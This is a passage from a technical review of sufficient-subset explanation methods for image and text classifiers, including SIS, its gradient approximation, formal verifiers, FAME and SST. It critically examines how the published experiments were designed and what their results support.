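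This gap in the guarantee can greatly change the size of an explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input of all ones, robust sufficiency requires fixing 251 features, the first and any 250 others. If the explainer fixes only the first feature and sets the rest at random, the rest add about 500 on average, and the total reaches 1,250 more than 99.9999% of the time.

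Small differences in the threshold can have similar effects below 100%, so Subercaseaux and colleagues let the threshold vary slightly. They argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly object to one that holds for 94.9997%. Their algorithm picks a random threshold from a narrow range around the requested one and looks for a smallest subset at that threshold. Sampling is unreliable only when a true pass rate is very close to the threshold, and a random threshold is unlikely to be that close to any of the few rates the algorithm has to estimate.

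For linear models, the algorithm also ranks features by how strongly their actual values support the prediction, then considers only the subsets made up of the top one, the top two and so on. In one of the paper's examples, which has five features, the pass rate is 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with the top feature fixed, 7/8 with the top two and 1 with the top three. Because the rate never falls as the algorithm fixes more features in this order, a binary search can find the smallest sufficient subset of 1,000 features in about 10 tests.

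The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but it increases sharply when the range is narrower or the allowed chance of failure is lower. The guarantee covers linear models with binary features and uniformly random replacements. Finding such explanations remains hard for decision trees even with a flexible threshold, which implies that it is also hard for neural networks.

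### Guarantees for explainers that only query the model

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a guarantee for any model with binary features. At each step, its algorithm looks for the feature that, once fixed, would make the model's output most stable under random changes to the others, and fixes it at its actual value. This amounts to following one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree. The algorithm then tests the fixed features by sampling new values for the others, and returns nothing if the test fails.

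The user chooses a pass rate and the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. On all other inputs, the algorithm returns a subset that reaches the pass rate. The upper limit on the subset's size depends on those two choices and on the average size, over all inputs, of the smallest robustly sufficient subset, but not on the number of features. The number of model calls grows only polynomially with the number of features.

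This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and its size limit is relative to an average. For a particular input, the smallest subset may be much smaller than the one the algorithm returns. Blanc and colleagues contrast the algorithm with Anchors, whose greedy search can return nearly all the features even for models whose smallest subsets average two features.

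A more serious limitation is the assumption that every combination of feature values is equally likely. For example, almost all arrangements of black and white pixels look like static, so a guarantee that covers 99% of them could fail on every recognizable picture.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) avoid this problem in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* by testing explanations on the inputs an explainer will meet in use. In one of their examples, a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". They define two measures:

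- Sufficiency is the share of photographs containing a zebra that the model also labels "savannah".
- Consistency is the same share among only those photographs that receive "contains a zebra" as their explanation.

One estimator of sufficiency uses a sample of real inputs and their explanations. For each input, it finds the other sampled inputs that the explanation also fits and calculates the share with the same label. It then averages these shares, counting zero for any input whose explanation fits no others. This takes one model call per input and doesn't require running the model on masked inputs.

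With $n$ sampled inputs, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most $4/n$ plus the square of a bias term. The bias comes from explanations that are too rare to fit another input in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ if the sample contains at least

$$R \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

inputs, where $R$ is the number of different explanations the explainer can give. For 64 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (so $\epsilon = 0.01$), this is about 440,000 inputs. The formula is very cautious. When they used decision trees to explain themselves, so that the true score was 1, a few samples were enough for a tree with 64 possible explanations. A tree with 2,048 needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9.

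If every input gets a different explanation, no sample is large enough to estimate an explainer's score reliably. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can then agree on every finite sample even though one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5. Their estimator gives low scores in such cases. On movie reviews, for example, it gave 0 to an explainer that highlighted every word, although those explanations were sufficient by definition. Anchors scored 0.61 for sufficiency, and an explainer that always highlighted the first word scored 0.48.

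The scores also depend on the population the model is used on. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

### Checks that never accept an insufficient subset

For robust sufficiency, an explainer can replace the exact test with a verifier that is sound but incomplete. Like the lower estimate in the three-feature model, the verifier accepts only sufficient subsets but may reject some of them. The explainer has to keep any feature that it cannot prove unnecessary, so its explanations tend to be larger than with the exact test.

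A small made-up network shows how this happens. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a), \qquad \text{lead} = h_1 - h_2 - 0.4$$

The lead is the winning class's score minus its rival's, so the label stays the same as long as the lead is positive. Neither input can be negative, so $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $b$, and the lead equals $b - 0.4$. For the input $a = b = 1$, keeping $b$ at 1 is therefore sufficient, because the lead stays at 0.6 whatever the value of $a$.

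Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit, can also be used to check the subset {b}. With $b = 1$ and $a$ anywhere from 0 to 1, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on the lead of $1 - 1 - 0.4 = -0.4$, which is negative, so the check cannot confirm {b}. The lead could be that low only if $a$ were 0 in one unit and 1 in the other. Both units use the same $a$, but the intervals do not record this.

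An explainer that tries to drop each feature in turn would keep $a$ because of this failed check. It would also keep $b$, correctly, because the label changes when $b$ falls to 0. It would therefore return {a, b}, twice the necessary size. It would never drop a necessary feature, because the calculated range always contains every lead that can occur.

Splitting the problem into cases makes the check more precise. If $a$ is between 0 and 0.5, the lead is at least $1 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. If $a$ is between 0.5 and 1, it is at least $1.5 - 1 - 0.4 = 0.1$. Both cases pass, which proves that {b} is sufficient. In a large network, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verifiers in the CROWN family instead bound each unit by linear formulas in the inputs. Here the two $a$ terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.6, but in larger networks these bounds are usually loose too.

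The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gets its one-sided check by merging similar neurons, and Bassan and colleagues measured how the degree of merging affects explanation size. On handwritten digits with a limit of 100 seconds, a network reduced to 10% of its neurons gave explanations averaging 507 of the 784 pixels. The average fell to 286 pixels at 50%, then rose to 373 at 90% and 409 for the original network. The smallest networks were too imprecise to confirm many subsets, while the largest took so long that the search ran out of time.

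Starting small and adding detail only where needed reduced the average to 204 pixels. Without a time limit, the only gain was speed. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

Time limits make even exact verifiers incomplete in practice. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested this in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, using a digit classifier with about 230,000 nonlinear units and a limit of 60 seconds per query. Over three images, the usual method kept an average of 452 pixels and took about four hours per image. It kept each pixel because the verifier timed out, and the verifier never found an example in which changing the pixel altered the label.

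Their alternative method marks such pixels "unknown" and lets them keep varying in later queries, which makes label changes easier to find. The explanations were about the same size, at 457 pixels, but took 74 minutes. For 207 of those pixels, the method found an input that changed the label. That input may also alter unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is necessary when the unknown pixels stay fixed.

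Explainers can also save time by testing many features at once. They cannot drop every feature that passes a separate test, because dropping either of two features may be safe when dropping both is not. To handle this, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds on how much each feature could reduce the winning class's lead. If the lead is 0.6 and three features could reduce it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the explainer can safely drop the first two together, which total 0.3, but not all three, which total 0.7. After dropping a group, FAME recalculates the bounds and looks for more features to drop.

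The table compares FAME with VeriX+, an earlier explainer that uses an exact solver. The last column shows the results when VeriX+ continues from FAME's subset. All figures are averages per image.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
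| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME's incomplete check was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations can be smaller because an input can have minimal subsets of different sizes, and the two methods drop features in different orders. The incomplete check left little to remove, since the exact solver removed fewer than nine further features on average. These tests allowed each pixel to change by only 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Boumazouza and colleagues note that the bounds become looser with larger allowed changes or deeper networks.

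A minimal subset may be much larger than the smallest one. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, bound the difference. If changing one feature alone can alter the label, every sufficient subset must contain that feature. If changing two features together can alter it, every sufficient subset must contain at least one of them. The number of such requirements that share no features is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient subset. If that bound is 5 and the explainer finds a subset of 7, its subset is at most 1.4 times the size of the smallest.

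After an hour of searching per image, the average ratio was 1.61 for handwritten digits and 1.19 for pictures of clothing. These ratios are far below the factors in the hardness theorems, but they don't contradict the theorems because the method calculates a ratio for each image after the search, without guaranteeing one in advance. The networks were also tiny, with 40 hidden units each.

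## How the authors of Batched Gradient SIS tested their approximation

Carter and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS for their study of overinterpretation, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Overinterpretation is their name for a classifier's confidence in pixels that mean nothing to people. As an example of a misleading signal, they mention a medical classifier that based its cancer diagnoses on rulers in the images. The rulers were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. Such a classifier does well on test images from the same source, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

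Demonstrating overinterpretation required sufficient subsets that were small and meaningless, but not necessarily the smallest ones, so an approximation that guarantees sufficiency but not minimal size was good enough. If 9% of a photograph's pixels are enough for 90% confidence, the smallest sufficient subset is no larger than 9%, so any unnecessary pixels only make the overinterpretation look milder than it is. Errors in ranking the pixels matter more for claims about where the sufficient pixels lie and for comparisons of subset size between classes or networks.

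### What exact SIS found on small photographs

Exact SIS was feasible on CIFAR-10, so Carter and colleagues ran it on three networks with a threshold of 0.99. The subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

They also reduced every image to the 5% of pixels that BackSelect masked last. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.3% of full images. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

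Four volunteers classified 100 images with 5% of the pixels showing, and were right 19% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 40% with 30% of the pixels showing and 68% with half. Four people is a small sample, but the gap between their accuracy and the networks' is very wide.

The subsets were also specific to the network that produced them. Carter and colleagues gave the ResNet18 subsets to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values, and the second network classified 25.8% of them correctly.

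None of these results depends on the gradient approximation, but the ImageNet results do. The paper has no similar test with volunteers for ImageNet, so its claim that the ImageNet subsets are meaningless to people rests on how the published examples look.

### The one direct comparison

Carter and colleagues compared Batched Gradient SIS with exact SIS in a short passage of the supplement. They ran the approximation on the CIFAR-10 test set for ResNet18, masking one pixel at a time ($k=1$), and drew a heatmap of how often each position appeared in a sufficient subset. The pixels in these subsets were concentrated at the edges of the images, unlike those from exact SIS.

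The method masked one pixel at a time, so the gradient ranking itself, rather than masking in large blocks, must have led to the different pixels. Carter and colleagues did not investigate why the ranking left edge pixels until last.

They attribute the difference to the two algorithms finding "different valid equivalent SIS subsets". They argue that both heatmaps accurately show sufficient pixels, because both algorithms check their subsets with the network. They add that overinterpretation does not depend on the algorithm, since both find subsets that people cannot interpret.

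This is a sound defense of the main claim. One small, meaningless subset on which the network is confident is enough to demonstrate the fault in a given image, however the explainer found it. But the subsets are "equivalent" only in meeting the same threshold. The passage doesn't report how large the gradient version's subsets were, although Carter and colleagues expected the approximation to do worse on size. Comparing average sizes with $k=1$ and the same threshold would have directly measured the gradient's effect on subset size.

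The heatmaps are also not quite comparable, because they use different cutoffs. The exact SIS heatmap shows the last 5% of pixels in every image, or about 51 pixels, which is twice the average size of ResNet18's sufficient subsets. The gradient version's heatmap shows only the pixels needed to reach 99% confidence. The different cutoffs could explain some of the difference between the maps, so the comparison is good evidence that the gradient changes which pixels the search finds, but not of how large the change is.

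### A bottom border made by ties

Exact SIS also produced a misleading heatmap for ResNet20, a smaller network, with the retained pixels concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that the way their program handled ties caused this.

A very confident network can give exactly the same rounded confidence for many different masked images. BackSelect then can't use confidence to choose which pixel to mask next, so the program breaks the tie with a fixed rule. If the rule always picks the earliest pixel in reading order, BackSelect masks the pixels at the bottom last.

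To test this, they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs during the search. The noise was large enough to break ties at random but far too small to affect any substantial difference between pixels. They repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 test images, and the retained pixels moved from the bottom border toward the center.

Both searches used the same network, so the bottom border reflected the program's rule for ties. That rule also decides between A and B in the three-feature model, because exact SIS first returns whichever one it did not mask first. A heatmap over many such inputs would show a strong preference for one feature, although both affect the model's output equally.

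The test was a good check on exact SIS, but Carter and colleagues reported no similar check for the gradient version. It is also unclear whether the edge-heavy pattern in that version's maps comes from the network or the search.

### The border pixels in ImageNet

The same question applies to one of the study's best-known findings. In an early version of the paper, Carter and colleagues used Batched Gradient SIS to find sufficient subsets for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified with at least 90% confidence. The pixels in these subsets were strongly concentrated along the image borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and in one of a traffic light, they lay mostly in the sky.

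Objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the center, so Carter and colleagues suggested that the network relies too heavily on backgrounds. They describe the finding more narrowly in the abstract of the published version, saying that border pixels are sufficient for training and testing.

The narrower claim is much better supported. For each photograph, a real model call confirmed that the network reached 90% confidence with only the selected pixels showing, and many of those pixels were near the border. The network can evidently classify an image as pizza when most of the pizza is hidden.

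The study doesn't establish whether the ImageNet network normally relies on the border. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS favored the border when exact SIS did not, so the border pattern on ImageNet could come from the network, the gradient ranking or both. Exact SIS was not feasible on ImageNet, so the study could not separate the two. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show how much of the ImageNet pattern is due to the ranking, because the networks and images were different.

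Another observation in the supplement fits this doubt. Carter and colleagues were surprised to find that the gradient version often masked the most salient pixels of an ImageNet photograph first. They concluded that those pixels were unnecessary for high confidence, which is true as long as the remaining pixels are present. It is also plausible, though untested, that the gradient underrated interchangeable pixels within the object, as it underrates A and B.

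ReX searches differently from Batched Gradient SIS and selects pixels in other parts of the image. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which ReX's subsets almost always lay inside or overlapped the area people had marked as the object. Both methods mask with zeros, so the mask value is unlikely to explain the difference. However, overlap is an easy test to pass when a subset covers a quarter of the image.

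ReX is also biased. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) explains that ReX's search, which narrows down from large regions, works when highly influential pixels are not among pixels with very little influence. This search would probably miss scattered border pixels even if they were sufficient, so neither map can be used as the correct answer for judging the other.

### Accuracy on a tenth of the pixels

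Carter and colleagues also tested the gradient ranking on all ImageNet photographs. They kept the 10% of pixels that the ranking masked last, replaced the rest with zeros, and measured how often the network still gave the correct label. They repeated this with 15% and 20% of the pixels, and with pixels chosen at random. Finally, they trained new networks on the masked photographs.

| Network and photographs | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
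| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, full photographs | 77.21% | 76.13% |
| Original network, top 10% of pixels | 73.87% | 45.14% |
| Original network, top 15% | 76.15% | 61.06% |
| Original network, top 20% | 76.75% | 68.35% |
| Original network, random 10% | 0.75% | 0.28% |
| New network trained on top 10%, tested on top 10% | 71.37% | 65.71% |
| New network trained on random 10%, tested on random 10% | 64.53% | 55.70% |

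Inception v3 classifies images correctly about 100 times as often with the ranked pixels as with random ones, so the ranking contains a great deal of information about what the network responds to. But random selection is a very weak baseline in a photograph with 89,401 pixels, and beating it doesn't show that the gradient ranking is close to an exact one.

The comparison with full photographs is more demanding. Inception v3 loses about 3 percentage points of accuracy when it is given only the top 10% of pixels, while ResNet50 loses 31. A 31-point drop means that the label changed on at least 31% of the photographs, so the top 10% of pixels was not a sufficient subset for those photographs. With 20% of the pixels, the label still changed on at least 8% of the photographs.

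This does not contradict the guarantee of sufficiency, because the accuracy test skipped FindSIS and kept a fixed share of pixels from the ranking, however low the network's confidence was.

The 31-point loss has several possible causes. The gradient may rank pixels less well for ResNet50 than for Inception v3, or ResNet50 may need a larger share of the image no matter how well the pixels are ranked. ResNet50's photographs are also smaller, at 224 by 224 pixels, so 10% of one is about 5,000 pixels, compared with 8,900 for Inception v3. Only an exact ranking of the pixels in the same photographs could separate these causes.

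On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy with the top 5% of pixels from exact BackSelect. The losses on ImageNet were larger, but they can't be attributed to the approximation alone because the two tests also used different images, networks and numbers of classes. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with the gradient ranking would have changed only the ranking method.

A second measure, top-five accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. For Inception v3, it fell from 93.5% on full photographs to 83.4% on the top 10% of pixels, three times the loss in ordinary accuracy. This is probably because BackSelect is designed to preserve confidence only in the predicted class. When that prediction is wrong, the ranking keeps evidence for the wrong label and can discard evidence for the right one.

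### What retraining can show

Carter and colleagues trained the new networks for a different purpose, to find out whether the retained pixels contain a real statistical signal or merely trigger one network's overconfidence. A new ResNet50 reached 65.7% accuracy on the top 10% of pixels, and a different type of network, DenseNet-121, did equally well on the same pixels. They concluded that the subsets contain valid signals that carry over to new photographs.

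Most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the ranking. A ResNet50 trained on randomly chosen pixels reached 55.7%, although the original network scored 0.28% on such pixels. Networks can evidently learn to classify photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, and choosing the pixels carefully adds 7 to 10 percentage points.

Even those extra points may not come from the colors of the retained pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the label. In its hypothetical example, a classifier must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If an explainer masks the object's pixels, a new network can learn the answer from the position of the masked region.

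They measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with masks from gradient-based explainers such as integrated gradients. A network given only the positions of the pixels the explainer had selected, not their colors, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images.

To avoid giving away the true label, Carter and colleagues selected pixels to support the class that the original network predicted, even when it was wrong. But Inception v3 predicts the true label for 77% of the photographs, and the choice of pixels may reveal its prediction. A new network could then score well by learning to recognize that prediction. Rong and colleagues did not test masks from SIS, so this fault is possible but not established.

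The Inception v3 trained on ranked pixels had higher top-one accuracy than the one trained on random pixels, but lower top-five accuracy (83.7% against 85.4%). We would expect this if the ranked pixels mainly conveyed the original network's single best guess. Training a network on the masks alone would test this explanation directly.

Even without this problem, retraining would be a weak test of the approximation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that a retrained network is a substitute for the original, and that conclusions about one may not hold for the other. In the ResNet50 results, the retrained network's 65.7% shows that the pixels contain useful information, but the original network's 45.1% is the relevant figure for whether they preserve its predictions.

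### When the size of a subset is the finding

Carter and colleagues treat larger sufficient subsets as a sign of a better classifier, because people recognize more when they see more of the image. On CIFAR-10, ensembles that averaged their networks' predictions needed larger subsets than the individual networks, and correctly classified images had larger subsets than misclassified ones. These comparisons used exact SIS, so the gradient approximation did not affect them.

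Other choices still affected the subset sizes. Carter and colleagues adjusted ResNet18's confidence scores to match its actual accuracy more closely, without changing its predicted labels. The average subset then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, partly because 99% confidence had become harder to reach. Fewer images also qualified for the search, so the two averages cover different sets of images.

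For ImageNet, they used Batched Gradient SIS with Inception v3 to compare average subset sizes across classes, which ranged from 1.1% of the image for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. The approximation could distort this comparison. A class may have large subsets because the network needs many pixels to recognize it, or because the gradient ranks its pixels badly and FindSIS has to restore many unnecessary ones. If the ranking were equally inefficient for every class, the classes would stay in the same order, but no experiment in the study tests whether it is.

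A rough comparison with ReX, another approximate method, favors Batched Gradient SIS. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, ReX's subsets for Inception v3 averaged 24% of the image, compared with about 9% for Batched Gradient SIS in the overinterpretation study. ReX also had the easier task, since it only had to preserve the top label, while Batched Gradient SIS had to reach 90% confidence. However, the two studies used different photographs, and the overinterpretation study used only ones that the network classified confidently. Neither method gives exact minimum sizes, so the comparison suggests only that the gradient search is competitive with another approximate search.

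Kelly and colleagues also found the opposite relation between subset size and correctness from the one found on CIFAR-10. For Inception v3, the subsets averaged 23% of the image for correct classifications and 27% for incorrect ones. The two results may differ because of the images, the networks, the search method or the rule for accepting a subset, so subset size may not depend on the classifier alone.

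### Sufficient pixels and pixels the model relies on

The final model call in Batched Gradient SIS determines whether a subset is sufficient for the network being explained, at the chosen threshold, when the other pixels are set to zero. So Carter and colleagues are right to call the outputs "real sufficient input subsets".

The call doesn't show whether the network relied on those pixels when it classified the full photograph, partly because a photograph can have many sufficient subsets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a search that collects as many minimal subsets of image regions as possible, and often finds several for one photograph. If an explainer returns only one of them, a heatmap of its choices reflects how the search works as well as how the network does. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022)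 reports that sufficient subsets can even support randomly chosen labels that the network never gave.

Removing the subset from the full image provides separate evidence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) measures sufficiency and necessity as distinct properties. ReX can also look for what *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls complete explanations, which are minimal sets of pixels that preserve the classification on their own and change it when removed from the image. They are generally larger than subsets that are only sufficient.

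In the three-feature model, {A} is sufficient, but removing A from the full input leaves the output at 1.0 because B is still present. The complete explanation is {A, B}, since removing both lowers the output to 0.1. Like A, border pixels in an ImageNet photograph could be sufficient for the label on their own but unnecessary when the object is visible. SIS checks this whenever it looks for a second subset. If the remaining pixels still reach the threshold, the network can make the same confident prediction without the first subset.

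## What later researchers found when they tested sufficient pixel subsets

In 2022, Hila Chefer, Idan Schwartz and Lior Wolf showed that a set of pixels can be sufficient for a label that the network never gave. They reported the test in an appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They picked four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. They used gradient-based SIS to search each photograph for pixels that supported each label in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. In all 20 cases, the search found a sparse set of pixels that made the network more than 90% confident in the random label.

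This means a sufficient subset isn't necessarily the network's reason for its answer. The pixels that support "shovel" can't be the reason for a decision the network didn't make, but they pass the same check as pixels that support the real label, because the network is confident when everything else is masked. Chefer and colleagues compare SIS to an adversarial attack, a search for an alteration that makes a model give a wrong answer.

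A made-up network with two labels shows how such subsets arise. It adds up the contributions of three groups of pixels, and a masked group contributes nothing.

| Pixels | Score for "dog" | Score for "shovel" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Whole image | 8 | 4 |

The usual conversion from scores to confidence turns a 4-point lead into 98%, so the model classifies the whole image as a dog and group 3 alone as a shovel, each with 98% confidence. The image contains some evidence for "shovel", and the search finds it by masking the evidence that outweighs it. Exact SIS would also return group 3 if run for "shovel", so this weakness does not depend on the gradient.

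Four photographs and five labels are a small sample. Chefer and colleagues did not run exact SIS for comparison, so their result does not show whether the gradient ranking made wrong-label subsets easier to find. SIS is normally used when the full image reaches the threshold, which guarantees that the search succeeds. But here a random photograph is very unlikely to reach 90% for "shovel", so the search could have failed, and strikingly it never did. They do not report how many pixels each subset needed. If random labels needed far more pixels than the predicted label, subset size would still carry some information about the network's decision.

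The result is less of a problem for Carter and colleagues' main claim about overinterpretation, because confidently predicting "shovel" from scattered pixels is another example of it.

### Four explainers under one robust test

In a larger comparison, *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) compared sufficient subset training (SST), the method it introduces, with SIS, Anchors and a method it calls gradient search. SST trains a network to produce an explanation along with its label, while gradient search adjusts a mask by gradient descent.

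An SST network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network also processes a masked copy of the input that keeps only this subset. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels, the second penalizes a different prediction on the masked copy, and the third penalizes large subsets. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between them.

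In the table, faithfulness is the share of test images whose subset passed the robust test, which allows an attack to change each pixel outside the subset by up to 0.12.

| Explainer | MNIST: pixels kept, faithfulness | CIFAR-10: pixels kept, faithfulness | ImageNet: pixels kept, faithfulness | Time per ImageNet photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.08% | 0.87%, 84.64% | 0.15%, 77.32% | 262 s |
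| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.51% | 20.88%, 86.47% | 20.29%, 88.94% | 119 s |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.56% | 60.70%, 92.41% | 78.97%, 90.92% | 267 s |
| SST | 1.42%, 99.28% | 12.99%, 90.43% | 0.46%, 80.88% | about 0.0001 s |

On ImageNet, SIS had by far the smallest subsets and the lowest faithfulness. Bassan and colleagues conclude that SIS trades faithfulness for conciseness, but several differences between the methods contribute to the gap.

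SIS looks only for baseline sufficiency, so the robust test measures something that it doesn't try to achieve.

A subset's size also affects its score, whichever pixels a method picks. Keeping another pixel can only make the attack harder, so gradient search has a large advantage when it keeps 79% of the photograph. The comparison doesn't include random subsets of the same sizes, which would have shown how much of each score came from size alone.

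SST has a different advantage, because each of its networks was trained against the same kind of attack later used to score it. The other three methods explained ordinary networks.

### How much the robust score depends on the subset

When SIS keeps 0.15% of a photograph, the attack can change the other 99.85%. The score is then close to the share of photographs whose label doesn't change under an attack on the whole image, which depends mostly on the network. On MNIST, the subsets ranged from 1% to 40% of the image, yet all the scores were between 97.5% and 99.3%. Scoring an empty subset would show how much the chosen pixels add to the score. Bassan and colleagues say that empty subsets generally do badly, but report no robust score for one.

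The attack was probably too weak to find many of the failures. It took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.10 within a range 0.24 wide. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, suggests how much a stronger attack might find. Its attack altered only 5% of each photograph's pixels, by at most 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), and changed the label on 57% to 99% of the photographs, depending on the network and on which explainer had picked the pixels.

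In the SIS row for ImageNet, attacking nearly every pixel, with a larger change allowed, altered the label on only 23% of photographs. The networks were different, the pixel scales may not match, and Trędowicz and colleagues deliberately attacked pixels that explainers had ranked highly. Still, the gap is wide enough that the faithfulness figures are best read as upper limits.

### Which SIS did they run?

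The technical appendix doesn't identify the version of SIS or the resolution of the ImageNet photographs. The running times are plausible for exact SIS on MNIST, where finding one subset takes 307,720 calls to a small network in 4.3 seconds, and on CIFAR-10, where it takes 524,800 calls in 195 seconds. They are not plausible for exact SIS on ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, which would need about 1.26 billion calls each. Finishing in 262 seconds would take 4.8 million calls per second, far more than one graphics processor can manage with the paper's ResNet50 network.

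The researchers must therefore have used a shortcut on ImageNet, such as gradients, larger blocks of pixels or smaller images. Without knowing which, we can't tell how much of the low ImageNet score came from an approximation inside SIS.

On MNIST, only 46.1% of the SIS subsets passed the zero-baseline test, although nearly all should pass if the search and the scoring use the same mask value. The low rate is puzzling because, according to the appendix, the MNIST masks were black for all methods, which would normally mean zero.

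This has a few possible explanations. The SIS program may have masked with another value during the search, such as the average that Carter and colleagues used. Black may no longer have equaled zero after preprocessing. Or the confidence threshold may have been below one half, which would let a subset pass even when another label scored higher. On movie reviews, where the mask was a special MASK token, 97.9% of SIS subsets kept the label, close to what the method guarantees. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, only 49.3% did. The low figures probably come from a mismatch between the search and the scoring, so they are poor evidence that SIS fails at its own task.

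SST explanations also depend on the replacement rule. On MNIST, subsets from the network trained for robust sufficiency passed the robust test 99.3% of the time and the zero-baseline test 11.8% of the time. Training for the zero baseline raised the zero-baseline pass rate to 96.5%, but the subsets grew from 1.4% to 23.7% of the image. On CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues trained one network with random replacement values within 0.12 of the original and another with values from the whole possible range. The first network's subsets contained 9% of the pixels and passed its own test 88% of the time, while the second's contained half of the pixels and passed only 16% of the time.

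SST also shifts computation from explanation to training. The ImageNet network took about 80 hours to train, compared with 21 for an ordinary one, and was 4.7 percentage points less accurate. SIS takes 262 seconds per photograph, so SST makes up the extra training time after about 810 explanations. But SST explains the new network, so it can't explain a model already in use. It also returns its subsets without checking them, and even under this lenient attack about 19% of the ImageNet subsets failed.

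### Masked inputs unlike the training data

An explainer that queries the real network gets its exact output for a masked image, even if the network never learned how to handle such images. Hase and colleagues illustrate this problem with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for one word, an explainer replaces the word with the MASK token and compares the two outputs. The token isn't in the dictionary, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the classifier's design, random starting values and training settings. That output then affects the explanation for every word.

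For a single trained model, Hase and colleagues reject the common objection that nobody can tell whether the model fails on such inputs because information is missing or because the inputs are unfamiliar. They argue that replacing the features clearly did change the model's output. They object instead that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and are misled if chance settings helped to shape it.

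This argument fits the CIFAR-10 result in which most of one ResNet18's subsets failed on a second ResNet18 with different random starting values. Those subsets came from exact SIS, so a more accurate search would not have prevented these failures.

Hase and colleagues measured how unfamiliar different masks are to language models. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa with different random seeds, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and recorded the loss of accuracy. Using the MASK token, or blocking the model's attention to the removed words, reduced accuracy the least. Averaging predictions over plausible replacement words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method.

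To make the training data more like masked inputs, they also added a copy of every training example with the same label and at least half of its words masked at random. This lowered accuracy on unmasked text by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

Explanations scored worse on networks trained on masked text. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues measured how confidence changed when only the selected words remained. With the best subsets from a random search, ordinary networks became 1.5 points more confident on average, even though most of the words were missing, while networks trained on masked text became 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find subsets that push confidence toward 100%. The random-label subsets may have benefited from the same effect, although Chefer and colleagues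 didn't test for it.

Training on masked inputs changes the model, so it cannot fix explanations of an existing model. Bassan and colleagues add that random masking does not settle which features to mask or how many, and may mask essential features. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), avoids random choices by training on masks that the network produces.

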